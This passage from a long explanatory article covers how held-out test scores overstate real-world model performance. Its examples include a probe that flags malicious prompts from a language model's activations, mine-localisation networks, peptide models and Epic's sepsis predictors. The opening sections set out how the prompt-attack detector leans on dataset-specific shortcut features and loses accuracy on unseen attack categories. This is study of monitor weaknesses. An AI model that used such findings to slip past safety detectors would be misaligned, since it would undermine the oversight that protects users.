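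The size of the gap depends on what the tester leaves out. When Fomin left out one whole category of attack at a time, the AUROC fell by another 2.8 points. Accuracy on plainly harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because the benchmark's two datasets of such requests resemble each other and this test left out both. Real traffic could differ from all 18 datasets by more or less than they differ from one another.

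The 0.912 may also exaggerate the confusion somewhat. It comes from ranking scores from separately trained probes in a single list, and those scores may not be on the same scale. The best cut-off for calling a prompt malicious ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Within single mixed datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994.

### What a sparse autoencoder added

After measuring the gap, Fomin looked inside the probe. Individual activations are hard to read because each one responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites the activations as a few active features, meant to be readable one by one. The one for Llama has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active at a time. Fomin trained a probe on these features, which gave each feature j a weight wⱼ, and then checked how much of that weight survived when each dataset i was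 left out:

rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is the feature's weight after training without dataset i, and rⱼ is called its retention. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 when the probe trains on everything. If the weight stays near 2 whichever dataset is missing, retention is close to 1. If it drops to 0.06 when one dataset is missing, retention is 0.03, however stable the weight was in the other rounds. Fomin found a feature that depended on the Jayavibhav dataset and had a retention of about 3%. A negative retention means the feature switched from counting towards one class to counting towards the other.

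Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features on each model, 14 were shortcuts on Llama (28%) and 22 on Gemma (44%). Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 reduces the Llama share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts barely separated malicious prompts from benign ones. The other six did separate them, but only when certain datasets were in the training mix, so comparing how often each feature appears in malicious and benign prompts would not have exposed them.

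Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is illegitimate. Nearly all the password-stealing prompts in the benchmark come from Mosscap, so a feature that correctly detected password-stealing attempts could also lose its weight when Mosscap was missing. Mosscap accounts for six of the 14 flagged features. When Fomin deleted all 14, the AUROC changed by only about 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap.

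Retention comes from the leave-one-out test, since measuring it requires retraining the probe without each dataset. The SAE's contribution was to attach the weights to features that a person can look up and name. Fomin also adjusted explanations of individual decisions by multiplying each feature's contribution by its retention, rⱼ. This changed the top 20 features for 98.1% of 1,000 prompts, but Fomin left testing whether people judge the new lists to be better to future work.

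Knowing about the shortcuts didn't lead to a fix either. Fomin tried seven standard remedies and measured how each changed accuracy on left-out datasets. Four ways of reweighting the training examples didn't improve accuracy, and the worst lowered it by a point. Training the probe against an adversary that predicted the dataset raised accuracy by 0.4 points, though the results varied by seed. Deleting the 22 flagged features on Gemma raised it by 0.7 points.

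The most informative failure was removing the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified the dataset. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on one set of email attacks but fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent and by 1.75 overall, whereas removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Removing the information that identifies a dataset seems to damage the information that identifies an attack, because the two overlap. Fomin tuned these remedies only to a reasonable extent, so better versions might work better.

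### New phones and new people

A second study split sensor data by device and by person. Satellite navigation doesn't work underground, but ore distorts the Earth's magnetic field, so each stretch of a mine has a magnetic signature that a phone can record. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) carried three phones through an old silver mine and trained neural networks to recognise 95 locations, most of them a stretch of tunnel combined with a walking direction.

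They trained the same 112 network configurations under three splits and scored them by macro precision. Precision for a location is the share of the network's predictions of that location that are correct, and macro precision is the average over all locations. The median was 0.992 with a random split, 0.797 when the test data came from a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when the test data came from a new person carrying a new phone. Guessing would give about 0.01, so the networks had learned something useful, but a miner who relied on the 0.992 figure would be badly misled.

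The same pattern appeared in a former uranium mine, where the best network's precision fell from 0.999 to 0.826 on a new phone and to 0.611 with a new person. The effects of phone and person are harder to separate in the mine than at the first site, because each person in the mine always carried the same phones, so a change of phone could also be a change of person.

Scores on the random split were also a poor guide to which inputs to use. Platte and colleagues gave some networks the phone's tilt as well as the magnetic readings. In the uranium mine, adding tilt raised precision by a median of 0.010 on a random split and lowered it by 0.202 on a new phone. In the silver mine, the gain was 0.167 and the loss 0.087. A plausible reason is that the way someone holds a phone identifies a particular walk, which helps only if the test data include other moments from that walk. This would make tilt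 a shortcut, and the researchers found its effect by comparing scores with and without it.

### How leakage inflates the score

In the two-hospital example, rule B's held-out score was at least correct for the first hospital. Leakage can make a random split overstate accuracy even at that hospital.

The mine networks take the magnetic signal in windows of up to 700 readings, or 14 seconds of walking. If each window is L readings long and a new one starts every s readings, neighbouring windows share (L − s)/L of their data. With L = 700 and s = 1, that is 99.86%. A random split then puts a near-copy of almost every test window into the training set. A new walk by the same person with the same phone would have no near-copies there, so the score overstates accuracy even for the people and devices in the dataset.

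Platte and colleagues checked this by spacing the windows further apart. Increasing the step from 2 readings to 20 lowered the random-split precision by a median of 0.042, and increasing it from 2 to 100 lowered it by 0.256. Part of the drop comes from having fewer training windows.

Biological data leak in a less obvious way. Peptides (short chains of amino acids) come in families that share an ancestor, and relatives tend to have similar properties. In *ReLaG*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in a simulation. They generated 15,000 peptides in 1,000 families, along with a property for a model to predict, then generated a second dataset the same way to represent the peptides the model would be used on in production. They scored the model by Pearson correlation, which is 1 when predictions and true values lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no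 linear relation.

With a random split, the correlation was 0.86 in the test and 0.74 in production. The process that generated the peptides hadn't changed, but 98.4% of the test peptides had a close relative in the training set, while the production peptides came from new families. When Lavertu and colleagues kept each family entirely on one side of the split, the average difference between test and production was 0.006 or less. Three methods of inferring the families from the sequences did about as well. Splitting by family therefore removed the overestimate, at least in a simulation where the researchers knew how the data arose.

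In *Refnd*, the same group (Lavertu, Côté and colleagues, 2026) also studied 11,059 real peptides that kill or inhibit microbes. They used a linear model and a small neural network to predict how much of each peptide it takes to stop *E. coli* growing. On a random split, the network scored 0.664 and the linear model 0.599. When the split kept peptide families apart and the training sets were the same size, the network scored 0.505 and the linear model 0.516. A developer who trusted the random split would have chosen the more complex model for an advantage that disappears on new families.

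They had no production data, so nobody can confirm that 0.505 is the right figure. It might be too low for a laboratory that mostly tests small variations on known peptides, since the network did much better on test peptides with close relatives in the training data (0.729) than on those without (0.498). The right split depends on how people will use the model. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 on evaluation, mainly of language technology, and also concluded that no single way of splitting data suits every purpose. A random split is fine when records are close to independent. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the *ReLaG* method found no groups to keep together and so produced a random split.

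A random split can be too easy even without near-copies in the test data. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, considered all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Adding them digit by digit takes only 200 rules, such as "3 plus 4 with a carry of 1 gives 8 and no carry". If a tester holds out a random fifth of the sums, the remaining sums still use every rule, and a program that only looks up rules found in those sums gets every held-out sum right. When Shintani instead held out sums with long chains of carries, the same program got none right.

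Shintani also trained a very small language model on the full set of sums. It answered 92% correctly in the format it had trained on, such as 49+07. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero before each number, as in 049+007, the model answered 0.08% correctly. This is an extreme result from a tiny model that had never seen the longer format, but the arithmetic was unchanged.

### Retraining with a different seed

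The experiments so far changed the data. In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues looked for underspecification by retraining models on the same data. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, and they scored 75.9% on ImageNet's validation set, give or take 0.11 points. The team also made 30 versions of a larger network, which scored 86.2%, give or take 0.09 points.

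These differences are too small to guide a choice between the copies. The validation set has 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75.9% has a standard error of about 0.19 points from sampling alone. On the stress tests, the losses varied from copy to copy, so the seed affected performance that matters in use. D'Amour and colleagues concluded that fixing such a network's ordinary accuracy still leaves substantial ambiguity about how it would perform on shifted images.

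D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing without a neural network, in 1,000 genetic models of eye pressure. People inherit many genetic variants together, which makes those variants almost interchangeable as predictors, so researchers usually group them and keep one from each group. Each of the 1,000 models uses a different selection from these groups. Accuracy varied much more between models on participants from other backgrounds than on British participants.

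They compared the models' rankings on the two groups with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.135, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.070 to 0.20. The usual rule for picking variants did slightly better than random picks on British participants, but not on the others.

Both experiments are now old, and networks have changed a lot since, but recent retraining results support the same conclusion. Platte and colleagues retrained some of their configurations many times without fixing the seed, and found one whose results fell into two clusters. Most of its runs must have worked well, since the average easily passed their test for use. But its 5th-percentile result was less than a tenth of what guessing would give. A team that trained this configuration once could have ended up with a network that worked or one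 that failed.

They therefore recommend judging a configuration by its 5% quantile, the level that 95% of its runs exceed. They applied this when they returned to the silver mine 34 months later, with a phone that hadn't existed at the time of training and a person absent from the training data. Over 299 trainings, the 5% quantile was 0.39 on the locations they could still reach, or 16.5 times chance. This is far below the random-split figure, but a mine operator can plan around it.

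### Collecting a new test set

The main evidence for held-out accuracy comes from researchers who rebuilt well-known test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image collection, following the original procedures as closely as they could. They then ran many existing models on both the old and new images. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new images for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

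The order of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set came with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had merely been tuning their models to the old test images, the latest models should have lost the most accuracy, but they did not. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

The size of the fall is disputed. Recht and colleagues tried to match the difficulty of the new images to the old by asking people whether each image fitted its label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that noise in those judgements made the new images harder than intended. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost on ImageNet unexplained, so most of the apparent failure of the models came from a flaw in the new test.

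In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to more kinds of shift, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera traps. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data. On a suitable scale, the points often lay close to a straight line, whatever the architecture, amount of training data or length of training. Where such a line exists, a developer who has measured a few models on both kinds of data can predict another model's accuracy on the shifted data from its held-out accuracy alone.

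This result is compatible with the genetic scores because the two experiments compared different kinds of model sets. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely differing quality. If one model gets 90% of familiar images right and another gets 60%, the first will usually do better on unfamiliar images too. D'Amour and colleagues compared models that were nearly tied on familiar data, so their ranking there was mostly noise and could predict little about their ranking on unfamiliar data. A hospital choosing between two finalists is usually closer to the second situation.

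### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The relation was weak for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for Camelyon17, a tissue-image dataset in which models must detect cancer in samples from a new hospital.

Later researchers found cases where the line slopes downwards. This can happen with the two hospitals if, at the first hospital, the scanner's tag is right slightly more often than the shadow. Models that rely more on the tag will then score higher there and lower at the second hospital, so the model with the best held-out accuracy would be one of the worst to use elsewhere.

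In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found such reversals in real data, including Camelyon17. They argue that earlier studies could miss these reversals because of the models those studies compared. Ordinary training maximizes accuracy on familiar data, so it rarely produces models that are somewhat less accurate on that data but more accurate on other data. Teney and colleagues deliberately trained models to differ from one another, which revealed the trade-off.

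Wrong labels are another cause. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) studied training data with mislabeled examples and many irrelevant features. A model can fit a wrong label by putting some weight on those features. This does little harm while the features behave as they did in training, but it can do a lot of harm once they shift. The researchers proved a lower bound on the resulting error for linear classifiers and showed the reversal in synthetic and real data. More data of the same kind didn't fix the problem and could make it worse.

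Two papers from 2025 question what we can conclude from the straight lines. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that a benchmark can test for shortcuts only if its shift makes the shortcuts harmful. Models that gain held-out accuracy from shortcuts should then lose accuracy on the shifted data, so the two accuracies should no longer fall on a line. Most popular benchmarks show a strong line, so they consider these benchmarks poor tests of reliance on shortcuts. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched within the shifted test sets and found coherent groups of examples, sometimes more than half the set, on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Because they searched for such groups, finding them is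 little evidence of how often a user would encounter one.

In the recent mine data, the random-split ranking of all 112 configurations had a Spearman correlation of only 0.33 with their ranking on a new phone and 0.30 with their ranking for a new person. Both correlations were close to zero without the 16 configurations that used a deliberately poor input and failed under every split. Among the 83 configurations that scored above 0.95 on the random split, the correlations were −0.56 and −0.65, so those that ranked higher on the random split tended to rank lower on the new phone and for the new person.

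The rankings on a new phone and for a new person agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Some agreement is expected because the new person also carried a new phone. Still, the ranking under one realistic change, the new phone, predicted the ranking on the harder test much better than the random-split ranking did. The models were all variants of one type of network, tested in one mine, and leakage had inflated their random-split scores, so the result may not extend to cleaner data.

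### How large and how predictable the gap is

These experiments don't give a standard correction for held-out scores. Fomin's probe lost 1.2 points of accuracy on SafeGuard and 25.4 on Jayavibhav. The median mine network lost almost half its precision, while most of the loss on the new ImageNet images may have come from how people chose them. AUROC, precision and correlation are also on different scales, so these losses can't be averaged. And researchers often pick a shift because they expect models to do badly on it, so their results are a poor guide to how often deployed models fail.

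Developers can predict part of the gap from unlabeled data. Lavertu and colleagues compare production records with training records and check whether any way of grouping them makes the two look alike. They tried this on BELKA, a drug-screening competition in which every training molecule shared a chemical core that part of the test set lacked. No grouping made the training and test molecules look alike. According to an analysis they cite, none of about 2,000 teams beat random guessing on the molecules without the core. The teams could have anticipated this risk by checking the molecules alone, but they couldn't have used that check to decide which model to prefer. The divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem has the same limitation.

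Almost all of this evidence came from scores. Fomin's SAE analysis is the exception, and it began after the leave-one-out test had shown the gap. The other researchers needed more labeled data, more computing time or a better split. They also needed to know where each record came from and to suspect that its source mattered. A developer whose records have no device, site or family label can't leave out a group unless the groups can be inferred from the data, as they could for the peptides.

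## Records of models in use

A hospital that buys a prediction model can run it on its own patients and check the results. Many American hospitals have done this with the same few models, because they get their record-keeping software from the same company, Epic Systems. Epic stores the records of more than 325 million patients and offers hospitals models that use those records to score each patient's risk of some event. It trains these models on data from a small number of hospitals, so almost every customer uses them on patients from a hospital that wasn't in the training data.

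Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, gathered 22 outside tests of these models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. They pooled the AUROCs for each model and compared them with the figures in Epic's documentation:

| Epic model | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside studies | Range in outside studies |
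|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The sepsis model has had the most scrutiny. In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. At an AUROC of 0.65, the model ranks a random patient with sepsis below a random patient without it 35% of the time, while Epic's figures imply 17% to 24%.

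The deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, did about as well in outside tests as Epic had reported. So did a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, which scored 0.89 against Epic's 0.90, though only one hospital had tested it. The readmission model scored only 0.03 below Epic's figure, and its worst result came from 467 patients receiving antibiotics outside hospital. On ordinary inpatients at three hospitals around Duke University, it scored between 0.72 and 0.76. A developer's figure can therefore hold up at other hospitals, so the sepsis model's results need a separate explanation.

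A model's average performance across hospitals is a poor forecast of its performance at any one of them. In one network of nine hospitals, the sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more cases of sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. Patel and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. The model's AUROC was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients developed sepsis, and 0.72 at both of the hospitals with the lowest sepsis rates, under 5%.

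### Where the developer's figure came from

The gap shows that Epic's figure of 0.76–0.83 was too high for the ten hospitals in the pooled studies. That range is a 95% confidence interval from three sites, and Patel and colleagues found no single best estimate to go with it. The gap would also be direct evidence of how much a random split can mislead if Epic had used one, but Patel and colleagues don't say how Epic chose the test records, and Epic keeps the document behind a customer login. The company developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The test records could have been a random sample of those encounters, later ones, or all those from a site left out of training.

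Epic and its critics also counted different patients as having sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. The university's 2021 validation, by Wong, Otles and colleagues, used clinical criteria and found an AUROC of 0.63, a result Epic disputed. One of the university's researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and that the two sides differed over when sepsis begins and what counts as a case.

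*Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), an earlier test with an Epic employee among its authors, also used diagnosis codes. It followed 8,206 hospitalisations in Colorado and found an AUROC of 0.73, close to Epic's range. By those codes, 18% of the stays involved sepsis, compared with 6.6% in the 2021 Michigan validation. The hospitals and the definitions of sepsis both differed, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the labels.

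In a later study, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of Epic's model on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85 under a definition designed for public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one most common in clinical research and 0.94 under the one US hospitals use for quality reporting. Changing only the definition raised the AUROC by as much as 0.09, which is half the difference between 0.65 and the top of Epic's range.

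### Orders that give the answer away

Version 1 of the model used doctors' orders as well as patients' vital signs and test results. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* lists medication orders among the model's 50 variables. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the model then raised the patient's risk score, correctly predicting a condition the doctor already suspected.

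Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of sepsis predictions mattered in 77,582 hospitalisations in Michigan. They took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time and moved the cut-off earlier. A score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
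|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which doctors use to look for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. About 4.9% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, so the flagged patients in the last row were no more likely to have it than patients picked at random.

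Some of the drop may have another cause, since an earlier cut-off leaves the model fewer hours of data about each patient. But Bennett and colleagues had already seen a sign of the same problem in Colorado, where patients who crossed the alert threshold did so a median of seven hours after their first lactate test. The model didn't run in the emergency departments there, which would have delayed some of its scores.

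The antibiotic order is also present in real use, unlike the near-copies that inflated the scores of the mine and peptide models. Version 1 would receive the order as input in any hospital, so it would raise the model's measured accuracy even in a well-run test on new patients, unless the tester discarded predictions that came too late to help.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives three likely reasons for version 1's poor results: its predictors included antibiotics, its outcome labels weren't clinical, and its ability to generalise to new hospitals was limited. Nobody has measured how much each contributed.

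Version 1 was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A penalty during training keeps the weights small. As with FICO's credit models, anyone with access to the weights could have seen how much each input, such as an antibiotic order, added to a score. Outsiders had no access because the model was proprietary. Epic did have access and still released the model, so using a readable type of model didn't prevent the fault.

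A list of the model's inputs would have been enough to raise the suspicion, since any doctor knows why a colleague orders antibiotics. To measure the harm, Kamran and colleagues had to change the test. They used the model's scores and the times of the orders, and did not need its weights.

### Version 2 and its false alarms

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes corporate documents indicating that the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. Version 2 is harder to interpret than version 1. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

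Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, after each system had fine-tuned it on its own past patients. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83–0.86 that Epic had reported. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients, and version 2 outperformed it at every site and every threshold. When they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2 still had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

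Accuracy improved a lot as the model became less readable, but Epic changed the labels, the inputs, the type of model and the local training all at once, so the comparison can't show which change helped most.

The same study reports better results for version 1 than the meta-analysis does. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, and the lowest value equals the pooled average in the table above. Wong and colleagues included emergency patients and used the research definition of sepsis. Either choice could have raised the AUROC.

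A good AUROC can still leave a hospital with mostly false alarms. Three other measures explain why:

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flags.
- Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

If p is the share of all patients who have sepsis, the three are related by

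positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

At the University of Michigan, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of encounters, and at the threshold that Wong and colleagues chose, sensitivity was 0.60 and specificity 0.83. In 10,000 encounters, the model would flag 60% of the 410 with sepsis (246) and 17% of the 9,590 without it (about 1,630). Staff would receive about 1,876 flags, and about seven in eight would be false, which is a positive predictive value of 0.13.

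The false flags outnumber the true ones because there are 23 times as many patients without sepsis as with it. For half the flags to be right at the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 83% to about 97.4%.

AUROC compares one patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, so it takes no account of how rare sepsis is. The health systems in Oregon and Cleveland illustrate the difference:

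| Health system | AUROC | Encounters with sepsis | Positive predictive value | Score that gives 60% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 0.13 | 14 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 0.26 | 29 |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 3.5% | 0.25 | 37 |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 1.8% | 0.20 | 35 |

AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but a larger share of flags were false there than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

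The last column matters to anyone setting up the software, because a hospital has to choose the score at which staff get an alert. The score that catches 60% of cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more of its septic patients. A hospital can only find the right score by testing the model on its own records.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored scores from the first hour of care if no blood count was available, and excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. In Michigan, these exclusions removed 30% of sepsis cases. If we count those patients as missed, sensitivity falls from 60% to about 42%.

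### One score per stay or one every 15 minutes

Version 2 produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies reduce each hospital stay to its highest score. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared this method with evaluating the model hour by hour. They used 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area and a version of the model without local tuning.

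With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the model was evaluated hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Many hospitals silence repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been useful.

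The per-stay method has a built-in bias. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so they didn't count earlier alerts, even false ones. The model also had little time to raise false alarms about patients without sepsis, because most of them went home within hours.

Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop in a similar comparison with a 12-hour window, where the AUROC fell by 0.04 to 0.07. Their models were locally tuned, and they averaged the scores differently. Both results come from the same kind of records and the same product, so a buyer who sees "AUROC 0.86" needs to know what the tester counted as one prediction.

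Hospitals also have a limited number of nurses. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examined 85,160 encounters at NewYork-Presbyterian, which was considering using Epic's score to trigger alerts, and found that a model with a higher AUROC could do less good once staff capacity was taken into account. If a team can visit only 20 patients a day, only the top of the ranking matters, but AUROC gives equal weight to the ranking of patients whom nobody will visit. The result was calculated from past records, and the hospitals didn't test the competing models on patients.

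### Systems for cancer, eyesight and welfare

Outsiders have tested sepsis models unusually often, but similar problems have turned up elsewhere. IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), IBM publicised agreement with a panel of specialists as high as 96% in lung cancer, while a later Korean study found 48.9% agreement in colon cancer. Because the two figures cover different cancers, they don't show that agreement fell. The Korean figure rises to 65.8% if treatments that the program listed only "for consideration" count as agreement. For patients aged 70 and over, agreement was about 20%. Local guidelines and insurance rules explained part of the disagreement, and no test on American cases would have revealed their effect.

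Google's eye-screening program looks for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness, in photographs of the back of the eye. It had matched specialists on stored images. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and the program rejected poor images. It rejected about a fifth of the 1,838 images from the first six months, and those patients had to see a specialist elsewhere. A score computed only on gradable images leaves these patients out. If the program were right about 95% of the images it accepted, it would give a correct answer for only about 75% of the images it received.

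*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment to Create Fair Welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for officials to investigate. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The city's developers reweighted the training data, and the bias shrank on past cases. In a live pilot, the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead, and the city dropped it. Before the pilot, the developers had compared error rates by group, as critics of a single accuracy score recommend, but they had used old applications. The pilot was short, and some of the new differences could be chance.

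### Drift

A model that works when it is installed may not work two years later. Its performance can drift because the data, or the relation between the data and the outcome, has changed. For example, a laboratory may replace a blood test, a hospital may open a cancer ward, or doctors may change how they work. Epic built version 1 on records from 2013 to 2015, and Kamran and colleagues point to a US quality measure that encourages hospitals to treat suspected sepsis early. If doctors now order antibiotics on a weaker suspicion than before, an order is weaker evidence of sepsis, but version 1 still gives it the same weight.

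Drift is one of several possible reasons for version 1's low scores, and the validations can't separate it from the others. A hospital in 2019 differed from Epic's training sites in its patients and practices as well as in the date. To measure drift, researchers have to follow one unchanged model in one place.

Dutta and colleagues did this with version 2. They trained it on patients from the first five months of 2023, left it unchanged, and computed its AUROC every week from March to August 2024. They detected no drift over those five and a half months. The period is short, but it began more than nine months after the last training record, and the model's AUROC was still 0.89 under the definition it had been trained on.

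### When a model changes the outcomes it predicts

An alert is meant to change what doctors do, which complicates any test of a model already in use. The research definition of sepsis requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection, and hospitals identify suspected infections in their records by looking for orders for a culture and antibiotics. If an alert goes out for a patient whose kidneys are failing for a reason other than infection, the doctor may order a culture and antibiotics to be safe. The patient then meets the definition, and the alert counts as correct.

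This could noticeably improve the Michigan figures. If 100 of the 1,630 falsely flagged patients were counted as sepsis cases in this way, the number of correct flags would rise from 246 to 346. Positive predictive value would rise from 13% to 18% and sensitivity from 60% to 68%, even though the model would be no better at predicting sepsis.

Feedback can also make a good model look bad. If an early alert leads to treatment that prevents organ damage, the patient never meets the definition, and the alert counts as false. With 46 such patients among the 246, the positive predictive value would drop to about 11%, even though these are the patients the model helped most. This is the reverse of van Amsterdam and colleagues' self-fulfilling prophecies, which raise a model's score while patients come to harm.

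Wong and colleagues acknowledge that alerts may have inflated their accuracy figures, but they give two reasons to think the effect was small. The rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its historical level after version 2 arrived, and staff were already used to interruptions from version 1, which version 2 replaced. However, if any of the past records used for tuning date from when version 1's alerts were active, version 2 was tuned partly on decisions that version 1 had influenced.

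*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) had the same difficulty in two Houston emergency departments, where version 1's alerts were live throughout 2023. An alert could prompt a doctor to order antibiotics, and that order could then raise the patient's next score.

The cleanest remedy is to run the model silently, so it scores real patients in real time but nobody sees the scores. Dutta and colleagues did this, as did Tuttle and colleagues, and Patel and colleagues recommend it as the minimum before any hospital switches on alerts. A silent run prevents feedback from affecting the test and uses the hospital's own patients, scanners and routines, but it can't show how staff will respond to the alerts.

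### Which results reach print, and whether patients benefit

According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1. The pooled result for version 1 covers ten hospitals. Two of the three studies it pools used data from the same Michigan hospital over overlapping dates, so some patients are counted twice.

Nobody knows how typical those ten are. Hospitals where the model works as promised have little reason to publish, which would make the published record too negative. But Patel and colleagues suspect that researchers are less likely to publish unfavourable results, and that the true averages may be lower than theirs. The evidence shows that version 1 failed in several hospitals, but it isn't enough to estimate how often deployed models fail.

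Research on related models suggests that testing in use remains rare. In *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict outcomes for intensive care patients with sepsis. Of these studies, 64 reported some form of explainability, but only 27 reported external validation and three a prospective evaluation. Explaining a model is evidently much easier than testing it on new patients. The reviewers judged 45 of the studies to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of flaws in the analysis.

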